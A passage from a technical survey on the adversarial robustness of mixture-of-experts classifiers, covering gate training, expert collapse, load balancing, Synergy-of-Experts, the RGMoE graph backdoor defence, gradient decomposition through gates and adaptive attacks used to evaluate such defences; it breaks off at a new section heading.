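The schedule that takes the least compute trains the experts separately, freezes them and then trains only the gate. It preserves whatever robustness the experts already have and makes it easy to reuse existing models. Most of the compute is saved by not training the experts again. If the training attack passes through the whole mixture, each batch takes only slightly less compute, because the attack still needs gradients through the frozen experts and only the final update is reduced. But a gate with one weight per expert cannot fix a weakness that all experts share, such as the one in the last row of the table above.

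Xu and colleagues train the gate and the last layer of each expert, and leave the rest frozen. In a ResNet-18 for ten classes, that layer has about 5,000 of the network's 11 million parameters. Updating it can correct differences in scale between the experts' logits, or change how the experts use their existing features. Because the earlier layers are frozen, the experts cannot learn to extract new features, and weaknesses in those layers can remain. The schedule is useful mainly for adding an expert for a new kind of perturbation without retraining the others.

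A third option is to pretrain the experts separately and then train everything together. Meymani and Razavi-Far do this with nine experts, pretraining one on clean images, four on FGSM attacks and four on PGD attacks. The full training took about 240 GPU-hours on two H100s. Joint training can repair shared weaknesses, but it can also undo the specialisation from pretraining. In the joint phase, all nine experts train on the same batches of clean and attacked images, with a loss on their summed logits that pushes them in the same direction. They differ only because of their starting points and the gate's weights.

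Training the experts and the gate jointly from the start avoids separate pretraining and lets the experts divide the inputs among themselves, as they did in the vowel experiment. But the division then depends on small chance differences early in training, when neither the experts nor the gate have learned anything useful. The gate can send most of the inputs to an expert that happens to do slightly better, before the others have learned much.

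### Expert collapse and load balancing

The feedback that produces specialisation can also cause expert collapse, in which the gate sends nearly every input to a few experts. The others then receive almost no gradient and stop improving, so the gate uses them even less. A milder version occurred in the vowel experiment of Jacobs and colleagues, where mixtures of four or eight experts ended up with only two or three whose weights were not practically zero on every example. This did no harm, since the task needed only two or three linear boundaries. In a robust mixture, collapse can waste most of the capacity and leave an attacker with little more than one model to defeat.

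Meymani and Razavi-Far argue that soft gating reduces the risk of collapse because every expert always has some weight. Apart from pretraining, they use no other safeguard in the joint phase. But the vowel mixtures also had softmax gates, and a positive weight can still be too small to matter. The competitive loss used for the vowel mixtures made collapse more likely than summed logits would, so the comparison does not settle how well the argument holds for the newer system.

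A more direct safeguard is a load-balancing loss, which penalises uneven use of the experts. Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, use two such losses from earlier work on mixtures. The first adds up each expert's weights over a batch $B$ to get its importance $I_k$, then computes the variance of these totals relative to their squared mean $\bar I^{\,2}$:

$$I_k=\sum_{x\in B}w_k(x),\qquad L_{\text{importance}}=\frac{\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(I_k-\bar I)^2}{\bar I^{\,2}}.$$

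For a batch of 100 inputs and four experts, totals of 25 each give a loss of 0. Totals of 70, 10, 10 and 10 give 1.08, and sending everything to one expert gives 3. Equal totals can still hide uneven use, since one expert may receive a few inputs at high weight and another many inputs at low weight. The second loss therefore also includes $N_k$, the expected number of inputs that the gate sends to expert $k$:

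$$L_{\text{load}}=\frac{n\sum_k I_k N_k}{\big(\sum_k I_k\big)\big(\sum_k N_k\big)}.$$

It equals 1 when the gate uses all experts evenly and $n$ when one expert receives everything.

Balanced use does not guarantee good routing. A gate that gives every expert the weight $1/n$ on every input has an importance loss of 0, although it only does plain averaging. Strict balance can also force routing mistakes. If 10% of the training images are foggy and a mixture has one expert for fog and one for clear images, equal use requires sending the fog expert clear images that make up 40% of the training set. The trainer has to make the balancing loss strong enough to prevent collapse but weak enough to allow unequal use when some kinds of input are more common than others.

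### Synergy-of-Experts

*Synergy-of-Experts* trains models to cover one another's weak points. A toy problem from the *Appendix of Synergy-of-experts* (2022) shows the advantage of selecting one model over averaging several. Points near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) belong to one class, and points near (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to the other. The average of two linear models is still linear, so it cannot separate these classes, but a system that assigns some of the points to one linear model and the rest to the other can separate them.

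Cui and colleagues try to prove that choosing the model with the lowest loss on each input is never less accurate than a majority vote. When the majority is correct, at least one model is correct, and they assume that the model with the lowest loss is then correct too. That holds for two classes but can fail for more. Suppose the true class is deer, and two models give deer a probability of 0.40 and two other classes 0.30 each, while a third gives deer 0.45 and dog 0.55. The vote correctly returns deer, but the third model has the lowest loss and returns dog. Even where the result holds, finding the model with the lowest loss requires the true label, and the real system has only the second outputs' estimates of that label's probability.

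Training has two phases. In the first, PGD attacks each of the $M$ models separately, which yields $M$ adversarial versions of every image. All models then process every version. The second outputs learn to match the probabilities that the models actually gave to the true class, and the models themselves learn from the loss

$$\hat\ell=-\sigma\ln\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-\ell_j/\sigma},$$

where $\ell_j$ is the cross-entropy of model $j$. This is a smooth approximation to the lowest of the $M$ losses, and lies at most $\sigma\ln M$ below it. Model $j$ learns from the image in proportion to $e^{-\ell_j/\sigma}$. If two models have losses of 0.5 and 2, their shares are 0.82 and 0.18 at $\sigma=1$, and about 0.998 and 0.002 at $\sigma=0.25$. At $\sigma=1$, the formula is the log-mixture loss with equal gate weights, up to a constant. The competition from 1991 thus reappears here, except that the models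 compete over adversarial examples.

The second phase attacks the whole system. At each PGD step, the trainer selects the model with the highest estimate and changes the image to fool it. The selected model can change from one step to the next, so the attack can reach images that fool every model without being the worst case for any of them. The trainer then updates both outputs of every model on these images. The attack follows the gradient of the selected model's prediction but ignores the gradient of the estimates that determine the selection, so this phase only approximates the min-max objective.

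*Appendix of Synergy-of-experts* compares systems trained with and without the second phase under attacks transferred from other ensembles. The results were similar up to an attack budget of about 0.04, but at larger budgets robustness dropped considerably without the second phase. This agrees with the argument against attacking only single experts, although the test did not use white-box attacks.

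In their main experiments, Cui and colleagues used ResNet-20 models on CIFAR-10 and compared their system with three ungated ensembles and the mixture of Xu and colleagues. They trained each system at the budget used to test it, and attacked 1,000 test images with 50-step PGD from five random starts. They also designed two adaptive attacks. One lowers the selected model's estimate while attacking its prediction, and the other is designed to make the estimates differ from the true probabilities. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD, the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, and the gradient-free Square Attack, whose results come from the appendix.

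| l-infinity budget | Best competitor, PGD | Synergy-of-Experts, PGD | Synergy-of-Experts, adaptive | Synergy-of-Experts, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 77.7% |
| 0.03 | 41.1% | 47.8% | 45.6% | 54.7% |
| 0.05 | 25.8% | 30.4% | 28.9% | 36.3% |
| 0.07 | 20.3% | 24.0% | 21.8% | 18.0% |

The system led at every budget under PGD, and the adaptive attacks reduced its accuracy by at most 2.2 points. In the last row, however, Square Attack, which does not use gradients, left 18.0% accuracy, while the adaptive attack left 21.8%. An attacker who knows the gradients should do at least as well as one who does not, so the gradient attacks probably missed weaknesses at this budget. One of the ungated ensembles also did better than the system under Square Attack, with 21.3%.

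The lead was smaller under transferred attacks. When a system had to withstand 30 adversarial versions of each image, Synergy-of-Experts reached 61.1% at a budget of 0.07, against 59.3% for the next best system. At a budget of 0.01, it was about one percentage point behind the leader. Its clean accuracy was also sometimes lower than its competitors'. At a budget of 0.03, its clean accuracy was 80.2%, while one competitor had 85.4% clean accuracy and 40.8% accuracy under PGD.

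Expert collapse does not seem to have occurred. The *Appendix of Synergy-of-experts* argues that an adversarial example made against one model usually goes to another model that handles it better, so all of them keep learning. At a budget of 0.02, the three models had clean accuracies of 83.9%, 84.2% and 83.9%, and the combined system had 85.6%. All three therefore learned the task, but these accuracies do not measure how they divided the adversarial examples. Training for 100 epochs took 7 hours and 23 minutes, compared with 6 hours and 35 minutes for the fastest competitor.

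It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from extra capacity. The appendix argues that a single larger network would be harder to train, but has no experiment to support this. It does report that combining several models raised clean accuracy by 2.0 points for networks of depth 2 but only 0.6 points for networks of depth 20, which suggests that the method helps most when each model is too small for the task.

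### RGMoE

RGMoE, by Feng and colleagues, trains its gate to treat disagreement among experts as a sign of tampering. It classifies nodes in graphs, such as papers in a citation network. The experts are graph neural networks, which combine a node's own features with those of its neighbours. An attacker can add or delete links, insert fake nodes, or plant a backdoor. To plant a backdoor, the attacker attaches a small pattern of nodes, called the trigger, to some training nodes and labels those training nodes with a target class. The trained model then assigns that class to any node with the trigger attached. Unlike the adversarial examples discussed so far, these attacks also tamper with the training data.

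In a preliminary test, Feng and colleagues trained an ordinary graph mixture with 48 experts on data containing a backdoor. About a fifth of the experts were fairly robust, with the backdoor succeeding on them less than 20% of the time, but the gate sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to them. One likely reason is that the poisoned training nodes carry the attacker's label, so ordinary training rewards the gate for choosing experts that respond to the trigger.

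The first training phase tries to produce more robust experts. For each expert and node, the system estimates how much information each neighbour contributes to the expert's output. These estimates form a vector, and a diversity loss penalises pairs of experts whose vectors are too similar:

$$L_{\text{div}}=\operatorname{mean}_{v,\,i<j}\;\max\big(0,\;\cos(\mathbf I_v^i,\mathbf I_v^j)-m\big).$$

Here $\mathbf I_v^i$ is the vector of expert $i$ for node $v$, and $m$ is the highest similarity that the loss does not penalize. Experts that rely on different neighbours are less likely to fail on the same altered link or trigger. The experts and the gate are trained together in this phase, with the load-balancing losses described above.

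The second phase freezes the experts and trains only the gate. For each node, the system averages the predictions $p_k$ of all $n$ experts into $\bar p$ and measures their disagreement:

$$d(v)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_k(v)\,\|\,\bar p(v)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they become more different. The system flags a node as suspicious if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean. The gate trains on the given label for ordinary labelled nodes and on the experts' average prediction for suspicious ones. Before using that average, the system can multiply the probability of the originally predicted class by a factor $\rho$ below 1 and rescale the probabilities.

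A simplified case with two classes and soft weights shows why that factor matters. Suppose a trigger makes three experts give the attacker's class a probability of 0.9, while a fourth gives it 0.1. The average is 0.7, which the gate can match by giving the robust expert a weight of only 0.25, the same as in plain averaging. With $\rho=0.5$, the training target falls to 0.54 and the required weight rises to 0.45. With $\rho=0.1$, the target is 0.19 and the required weight is 0.89. If the three experts were right and the fourth wrong, the same procedure would teach the gate to prefer the wrong expert.

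Feng and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks on four graphs with 2,708 to 169,343 nodes. The attacks succeeded in 90% to 100% of cases against an ordinary graph network and in at most 3.2% against RGMoE. The strongest specialised backdoor defence also kept the rate below 6% in all but one combination of attack and graph, where it was almost 50%. When RGMoE had 12 experts, one of the attacks still succeeded more than 25% of the time on three of the graphs, but with 48 experts the rate was close to zero. The gate selects a sixth of the experts for each node, so even the largest version, with 48, runs eight.

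Results against altered links were more mixed. After an attacker changed 3% of the links in the largest graph, RGMoE classified 53.6% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 50.7% for the next best defence. On the smallest graph, a method that combines neighbours with a robust median did better than RGMoE at every attack strength. After changes to 5% of the links, for example, it scored 74.6%, compared with 70.1% for RGMoE.

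To separate the contributions of the gate and the diversity loss, Feng and colleagues removed each in turn. These are the success rates of two backdoor attacks, GTA and DPGBA, on a medium-sized graph, Pubmed, and on the largest, OGB-Arxiv:

| Graph and attack | Full system | Random choice of experts | No diversity loss | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed, GTA | 1.5% | 72.1% | 2.1% | 72.5% |
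| Pubmed, DPGBA | 0.6% | 25.3% | 82.0% | 82.2% |
| OGB-Arxiv, GTA | 3.2% | 78.7% | 18.4% | 79.6% |
| OGB-Arxiv, DPGBA | 0.0% | 2.0% | 90.9% | 97.6% |

The gate matters most against GTA, while the diversity loss matters most against DPGBA. Random selection works well when the diversity loss has made most experts robust, as it seems to have done against DPGBA on the largest graph. The comparison does not isolate the value of the disagreement score, because it used random selection as the alternative rather than a gate trained in the usual way.

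All the attacks in these experiments target graph networks in general, not the gate. An attacker who knew the design could look for a trigger that fools all the experts at once, so that they agree and the node's score stays below the threshold.

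## How an attack passes through the gate

Because an attack on a mixture can change both the experts' outputs and the gate's weights, the gradient that PGD follows has two parts.

### The expert term and the gate term

Take the mixture's output for a single class, $F(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)f_i(x)$. The product rule gives

$$\nabla F(x)=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i(x)\,\nabla f_i(x)}_{\text{expert term}}+\underbrace{\sum_i f_i(x)\,\nabla w_i(x)}_{\text{gate term}}.$$

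The expert term is a weighted average of the experts' gradients. The gate term is the effect of changing the weights while holding the experts' outputs fixed. An ensemble with fixed weights has only the expert term.

The same split works for the whole change between a clean input $x$ and an attacked input $x'$. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, write it as

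$$F(x')-F(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)\big(f_i(x')-f_i(x)\big)+\sum_i\big(w_i(x')-w_i(x)\big)f_i(x').$$

Suppose experts A and B both give deer a probability of 0.9 on a clean picture, and the gate gives A a weight of 0.3. An attack lowers A's probability to 0.1 and B's to 0.8, and raises A's weight to 0.8. The mixture's probability for deer falls from 0.90 to 0.24. By the formula, the experts account for 0.31 of this drop and the gate for 0.35.

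These shares depend on the order of the split. It is equally valid to multiply the change in weights by the clean outputs, and the change in outputs by the new weights. The gate's share is then zero, because A and B gave the same output on the clean picture, and the experts account for the whole 0.66. The two effects multiply each other (A's error does more damage once A has most of the weight), so no single number measures how much of the damage is due to the gate.

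### Why disagreement exposes the gate

The weights add up to 1 for every input, so their gradients add up to zero. Subtracting the same number from every expert's output therefore leaves the gate term unchanged. Subtracting $F(x)$ gives

$$\sum_i f_i(x)\,\nabla w_i(x)=\sum_i\big(f_i(x)-F(x)\big)\nabla w_i(x),$$

which is zero wherever the experts agree. With two experts it reduces to $(f_1-f_2)\,\nabla w_1$. An attacker gains nothing by moving the weights between experts with the same output, and gains most where their outputs differ most. But those are also the inputs on which a gate is useful, since any weights at all give the same answer when the experts agree. Making the experts more alike would protect the gate and remove the reason for having one.

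The gate term also depends on how easily the weights move. For two experts and a softmax with temperature $\tau$,

$$\nabla w_1=\frac{w_1(1-w_1)}{\tau}\,\nabla(s_1-s_2).$$

The factor $w_1(1-w_1)$ is 0.25 when the weights are equal, 0.09 when one expert has a weight of 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.99. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) derives the equal-weight case for a gate with linear scores, as part of a bound on how fast a mixture's output can change. They conclude that a mixture is fragile when two very different experts have similar, high weights.

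Puigcerver and colleagues attacked an image classifier with gates in several of its layers. The attacks changed many of the gates' choices, yet the network still made fewer errors than a gateless network of the same basic design. They suggest that trained experts on either side of a gate's boundary give similar outputs. This hypothesis fits the formula, but they did not compare the outputs directly.

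Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how often an attack succeeds without changing any gate's choice. They used a network with hard gates inside its layers, and trained the gates adversarially and the experts normally. Under 50-step PGD, every gate kept its original choice on 76.27% of the test images, but the attack still fooled the network on more than half of those. Protecting the gates is therefore of limited use if the experts they select are fragile.

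### Two limits on what a gate can do

An expert is right on an attacked input if it gives the true class a strictly higher probability than any other class. When the input and the experts' outputs on it are fixed, how much protection the experts offer depends on who controls the weights that combine those outputs.

If the attacker controls them completely, the mixture is safe only when every expert is right. To see why, suppose expert $j$ is wrong. The attacker gives it a weight of 1, and the mixture returns its wrong answer. Conversely, suppose every expert is right. For the true class $y$ and any other class $k$, the mixture's lead is

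$$F_y-F_k=\sum_i w_i\,(f_{i,y}-f_{i,k}),$$

where every bracket is positive. The weights are non-negative and at least one of them is positive, so the sum is positive too, and no choice of weights can change the answer.

At the other extreme, a perfect hard selector picks a correct expert whenever there is at least one.

Real hard gates fall between these limits. Suppose that expert A is right on 60% of attacked images, expert B on 50%, and both on 30%. At least one is then right on 80%, so a mixture with a hard gate can score anywhere from 30% to 80%. Compared with using A alone, the gate can lose up to 30 points or gain up to 20, depending on how well it chooses under attack. In *Robust Experts* (2025), most of the learned gates inside an adversarially trained network did not reach the highest accuracy under PGD, and some experts did better when used alone.

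Soft gating changes the upper limit because an average can be right when every expert is wrong. In the foggy deer example, averaging gave horse, which none of the three classifiers had ranked first. If the picture had shown a horse, the average would have been right. This cannot happen with only two classes, because if every expert favors the wrong class, their average does too.

Class-wise weights weaken the lower limit. Suppose expert A scores deer 0.40 and dog 0.35, while expert B scores deer 0.55 and dog 0.45, so both rank deer first. A class-wise gate that takes the deer score from A and the dog score from B gets 0.40 for deer and 0.45 for dog, so the mixture returns dog. An attacker who controls such a gate may be able to make the mixture misclassify an input even when every expert classifies it correctly.

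So far the input has been fixed, but an attacker can choose it. Against a perfect selector, the attacker must find one perturbation that fools every expert at once, whereas an attacker who fully controls the weights needs to fool only one of them.

### How much weight must stay on the robust expert

Suppose an attack makes a standard expert give the wrong class a probability of 0.95 and the right class 0.02. A robust expert, on the same image, gives the right class 0.60 and the wrong class 0.30. If the robust expert has weight $\alpha$, the mixture is right when

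$$0.60\alpha+0.02(1-\alpha)>0.30\alpha+0.95(1-\alpha).$$

This simplifies to $0.30\alpha>0.93(1-\alpha)$, or $\alpha>0.93/1.23\approx0.756$.

| Weight on the robust expert | Right class | Wrong class | Mixture's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.542 | 0.365 | Right |
| 0.8 | 0.484 | 0.430 | Right |
| 0.7 | 0.426 | 0.495 | Wrong |
| 0.5 | 0.310 | 0.625 | Wrong |

Plain averaging fails here, and so does a gate that gives the robust expert 70% of the weight, because the fooled standard expert is much more confident than the robust one. In general, if the standard expert favours the wrong class by a margin $m_s$ and the robust expert favours the right class by $m_r$, the robust expert's weight must exceed $m_s/(m_s+m_r)$ for the ensemble to choose the right class.

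For a softmax gate with temperature 1, this means that the robust expert's score must exceed the other's by more than $\ln(m_s/m_r)$, which is 1.13 in the example. A gate that gives the robust expert a weight of 0.95 has a score difference of 2.94, so an attacker has to reduce it by 1.81. If the same perturbation also cuts the robust expert's margin from 0.30 to 0.10, the required weight rises to about 0.90, and the attacker only has to reduce the score difference by 0.71. An attack that partly succeeds against both the gate and the robust expert can therefore cause a wrong answer even when neither effect would be enough alone.

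### Hard routing and shattered gradients

An attack can exploit the gate only if it can find how to change the input to shift the gate's weights. Under hard routing the weights are 0 or 1, so they stay constant until the input crosses a boundary and then jump. The gate's term in the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the boundary. PGD follows only the gradient of the selected expert. If that expert is robust, the gradient does not indicate that a slight change in another direction would switch the gate to a fragile one.

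*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) calls missing or incorrect gradients like these "shattered gradients". It describes two other kinds of obfuscated gradient: stochastic gradients, which come from randomness at test time, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. The paper examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

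A soft gate can have a milder form of the same problem. When one expert has a weight of 0.9999, the factor $w_1(1-w_1)$ is about 0.0001. L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of the total gradient, so a gate term this small rarely affects the step, even though a larger move might change the weights a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues show how misleading a standard attack on a hard gate can be. They used clean CIFAR-10 images to train four ResNet-18 experts and a gate that selects one of them, then attacked this mixture using 50-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

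| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.14% |
| PGD on the gate alone | 54.67% |
| PGD on the whole mixture | 52.54% |
| PGD with a smooth substitute for the gate | 46.02% |
| AutoAttack on the whole mixture | 14.25% |
| PGD on the experts alone | 3.11% |

The attack on the experts alone holds the gate's weights at their clean values while it computes the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues then ran the complete mixture on the perturbed input. An attacker who knows the whole system can do the same, so the mixture's true robust accuracy is at most 3.11%. The attack that gave 52.54% missed many perturbations that work, probably because the gate switched experts between steps and progress against one expert did not carry over to the next.

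Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that the experts are more vulnerable than the gate. The experts are clearly vulnerable, but the attack on the gate alone was a weak test. The attack computes the perturbation from the experts' outputs on the clean image, so when the experts agree on that image, it doesn't push the weights in any particular direction.

### How an adaptive attack responds

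One way to attack a hard gate is to use a smooth surrogate, in which softmax weights replace the hard choice. Zhang and colleagues used the surrogate throughout the attack and then tested the perturbations on the real mixture. Athalye and colleagues instead keep the original forward pass and use the smooth version only to compute gradients. For a hard gate, this means that the selected expert still makes the prediction, while the gradient flows back through softmax weights. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth version in both passes was far less effective against one defence and completely ineffective against another. Their method might therefore have reduced the 46.02% further.

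Another remedy is to average gradients over a neighbourhood. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used it against a defence that keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, much as top-$k$ selection does with experts. Ordinary PGD found adversarial examples almost by chance, because the loss jumped up and down. Averaging the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each step gave a usable direction. Accuracy fell from the published 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for an adversarially trained version. A single gate with a few experts has far fewer jumps than this network, so it should be easier to attack.

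Tuning a standard attack and running it for longer can also matter as much as using a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues re-tested an ensemble with a published robust accuracy of 48.4% at a budget of 0.01. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps instead of 10 reduced it to 10%. Three restarts per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image and moves back towards the original, eventually reduced it to 0%. To attack three models that decided by majority vote, Tramèr and colleagues targeted the average of the models' probabilities, which is smooth, and reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

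An attacker can also set separate goals for the gate and an expert. This closely resembles attacking a classifier guarded by a detector of adversarial examples, where the image must fool both. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) points out that the gradients for the two goals can conflict, and uses two methods from earlier work to deal with this. In the first, the attacker pursues only the goals not yet reached. The second removes from each gradient the part that lies along the other goal's gradient. An attacker using the first method on a mixture would push the gate towards a fragile expert until that expert had enough weight to determine the answer, then spend the remaining steps on fooling the expert. Conflict between the goals can still protect a mixture, particularly one whose gate recognises the type of attack.

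No single attack is always the strongest. Zhang and colleagues tested an adversarially trained version of their mixture and measured 53.74% accuracy when PGD attacked the whole system and 73.85% when it attacked only the experts, the reverse of the earlier ordering. They measure robustness as the lowest accuracy under any one attack. Athalye and colleagues recommend choosing the best attack separately for each image, which gives the stricter union accuracy.

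### Random gates

Some defences change the gate at random each time the system runs, so that an attacker cannot know the weights in advance. A gradient computed with one random draw may be of little use against the next. The standard attack averages the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Athalye and colleagues used it on a defence that randomly switches off activations, whose designers had tested the defence with a single gradient step. Averaging over ten draws at each step reduced accuracy to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

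A random choice among a few experts is even easier for an attacker to handle. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes that the attacker can compute the expected loss exactly. If the gate picks expert $i$ with probability $q_i$, this loss is $\sum_i q_i L(f_i(x),y)$, and computing it takes one pass through each expert.

An attack can be weak even when it computes the average over the classifiers exactly. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) analyses ensembles that choose a binary linear classifier at random, and shows that each step of averaged PGD is equivalent to attacking one auxiliary linear classifier. Suppose two equally likely classifiers have opposite gradients at an image that both classify correctly with the same confidence. The gradients cancel and the attack does not move, even though crossing either classifier's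 boundary would make the system wrong half the time. The ARC attack avoids this by estimating the direction to each classifier's boundary separately.

*Ensemble-in-One*, by Cai, Ning and colleagues (2021), duplicates each of the 21 convolutional layers of a ResNet-20 and picks one copy of each at random. This gives $2^{21}$, or about two million, possible paths, which is too many to average exactly. The choice ignores the input, so these gates are not learned. Cai and colleagues accept that averaging can partly defeat randomness at test time, and their main results come from a single fixed path. That path kept 51.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD with five restarts and a budget of 0.01. Because the path was fixed, random gates cannot have inflated this figure.

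Immunity, the system that Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) present in *Enhancing the "Immunity" of Mixture-of-Experts Networks for Adversarial Defense*, relies on randomness at test time. It combines five GoogLeNets (a standard convolutional network) using a random switch gate. The gate learns its parameters in the usual way, but the system randomly permutes them whenever it classifies an image. Two additional training losses encourage the experts to use different parts of the image and to keep their focus in stable positions.

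Han and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They used FGSM and 20-step versions of PGD, BIM (PGD without a random start) and MIM (which adds momentum).

| Model and training | Clean | FGSM | BIM | MIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ordinary | 95.01% | 47.64% | 45.39% | 44.54% | 38.10% |
| Immunity, ordinary | 93.46% | 60.24% | 62.19% | 61.69% | 54.72% |
| GoogLeNet, adversarial | 89.40% | 57.67% | 56.88% | 57.23% | 50.09% |
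| Immunity, adversarial | 88.25% | 64.74% | 64.32% | 62.98% | 59.81% |

Immunity did better than a single GoogLeNet under every attack, but several results suggest that the attacks were too weak. With ordinary training, Immunity kept 60.24% accuracy under the one-step FGSM and 62.19% under the 20-step BIM. Athalye and colleagues list this pattern as a sign of obfuscated gradients, because an iterative attack should be stronger than a one-step attack. Accuracy was 7.5 points lower under PGD than under BIM, although the two attacks differ only in their starting point, so more restarts would probably have lowered it further. Even the undefended GoogLeNet kept 38.10% accuracy under PGD, whereas 20 steps of PGD fooled a standard classifier on 99.9% of images in the test by Bai and colleagues. The random gate therefore cannot be the only reason the attacks were weak.

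Han and colleagues reported no tests with AutoAttack, repeated restarts or averaging over random draws. Removing the two additional losses lowered accuracy under PGD from 54.72% to 48.44%. The researchers did not compare the random gate with the same gate held fixed, so the results do not show whether the random switching helped.

The design also suggests a simple adaptive attack. If the permutation reassigns the gate's five weights among the experts, with every order equally likely, then each expert is equally likely to receive each weight. Since the weights add up to 1, each expert's expected weight is 1/5 on every image, and the system's expected output is the plain average of the five experts, whatever the gate has learned. An attacker could run standard PGD on that average, with many steps and restarts and no random sampling, and then test the resulting images on the full system over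 repeated random permutations.

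## Experts trained for different kinds of attack

A gate can help only where its experts differ, and models trained against different norms differ a great deal. A natural design is to train one expert for each norm and use the gate to identify the attack on each image. This works only if the attack leaves a trace the gate can detect and the gate's mistakes don't reduce accuracy too much.

### Why robustness to one norm can cost robustness to another

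In the artificial task that Tramèr and Boneh used to explain the conflict between l-infinity and l1 robustness, the attack leaves no such trace. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ with probability $p_0$. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is a constant divided by $\sqrt d$. The l-infinity attacker may change every value by $2\eta$, which is enough to move the mean of the weak features from $y\eta$ to $-y\eta$. The l1 attacker has a total change of 2 to spend, which is enough to flip the strong feature. If the strong feature starts out right, the attacks have these effects:

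| True class | Attack | Strong feature | Weak features lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | l-infinity | + | − |
| Positive | l1 | − | + |
| Negative | l-infinity | − | + |
| Negative | l1 | + | − |

Positive inputs after the l-infinity attack have the same distribution as negative inputs after the l1 attack, even counting the inputs whose strong feature was wrong from the start. Any classifier that gets one of these cases right therefore gets the other wrong, which is why the average error can't be below one half. A gate that could identify the attack from such an input could also identify the input's class.

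Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between l-infinity noise and small rotations or shifts. The rotation or shift attack hides the strong feature by moving it to one of $N$ positions, and the average error is then at least one half minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N=49$.

The conflict between norms is milder on real images, which contain more information than this toy task. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the networks that Tramèr and Boneh trained against several attacks usually had an error rate 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each attack alone. A gated mixture is meant to recover this lost accuracy.

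Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of perturbation, may be robust to neither. The l1 specialist can be wrong and very confident under an l-infinity attack, and vice versa. Plain averaging then fails under both attacks because, as explained earlier, a confident wrong expert outweighs a less confident correct one.

### One model against several attacks

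The baselines for any such mixture are single networks trained to resist all the attacks at once. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two simple ways to train them, AVG and MAX. Both run a separate PGD attack for each norm on every training image. AVG trains on all the resulting adversarial examples, while MAX trains only on the one with the highest loss for each image.

The choice between AVG and MAX affects which compromise the network reaches. Suppose one set of parameters gives an image a loss of 0.2 under the l-infinity attack and 2.0 under the l1 attack, while another gives 1.2 under both. AVG favours the first set because its mean loss is lower (1.1 against 1.2), while MAX favours the second because its worst loss is lower (1.2 against 2.0). MAX therefore targets union accuracy more directly, since union accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly under every attack.

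In both recipes, each attack explores only its own norm. Maini and colleagues instead proposed multi steepest descent (MSD), a single attack that reconsiders the norm at every step:

$$\delta_p^{t+1}=\Pi_p\big(\delta^{t}+v_p(\delta^{t})\big)\ \text{ for each norm } p,\qquad \delta^{t+1}=\arg\max_{\delta_p^{t+1}}L(x+\delta_p^{t+1},y).$$

Here $v_p$ is the step of fixed size in norm $p$ that raises the loss fastest, and $\Pi_p$ brings the result back inside that norm's budget. The attack tries one step per norm from the same starting point and keeps whichever gives the highest loss.

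For example, take an input with 100 values and step sizes of 0.01 for l-infinity, 0.05 for l2 and 0.3 for l1. To a first approximation, the steps raise the loss by the following amounts:

| Gradient | l-infinity step | l2 step | l1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry is 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| One entry is 10, the rest are 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.0 |

MSD takes the l-infinity step when many input values each affect the loss a little, and the l1 step when one value affects it a lot. It can switch between them during a run as the gradient changes. The final perturbation lies within the budget of the norm chosen at the last step, so it stays within the union of the budgets. With three norms and $K$ steps, MAX and AVG each compute $3K$ gradients per batch, while MSD computes $K$ gradients plus three loss evaluations per step, which take less compute than gradients.

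On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues found that MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0% under l-infinity, l2 and l1 attacks, compared with 40.6% for the simpler recipes. On MNIST, MSD reached 58.4% and the simpler recipes at most 42.1%. Obfuscated gradients were part of the difficulty on MNIST. Tramèr and Boneh found that an MNIST network trained against gradient attacks in all three norms withstood l-infinity attacks but only appeared to resist l2 and l1 attacks, and gradient-free attacks cut its accuracy to 52%. Adversarial training with several strong attacks can therefore make those attacks fail without making the model robust, and the same could happen with a mixture.

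The problem remains despite these methods. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) write that adversarially trained models still have low union accuracy, and that good union accuracy is hard to combine with good clean accuracy.

### Identifying the attack, then choosing the expert

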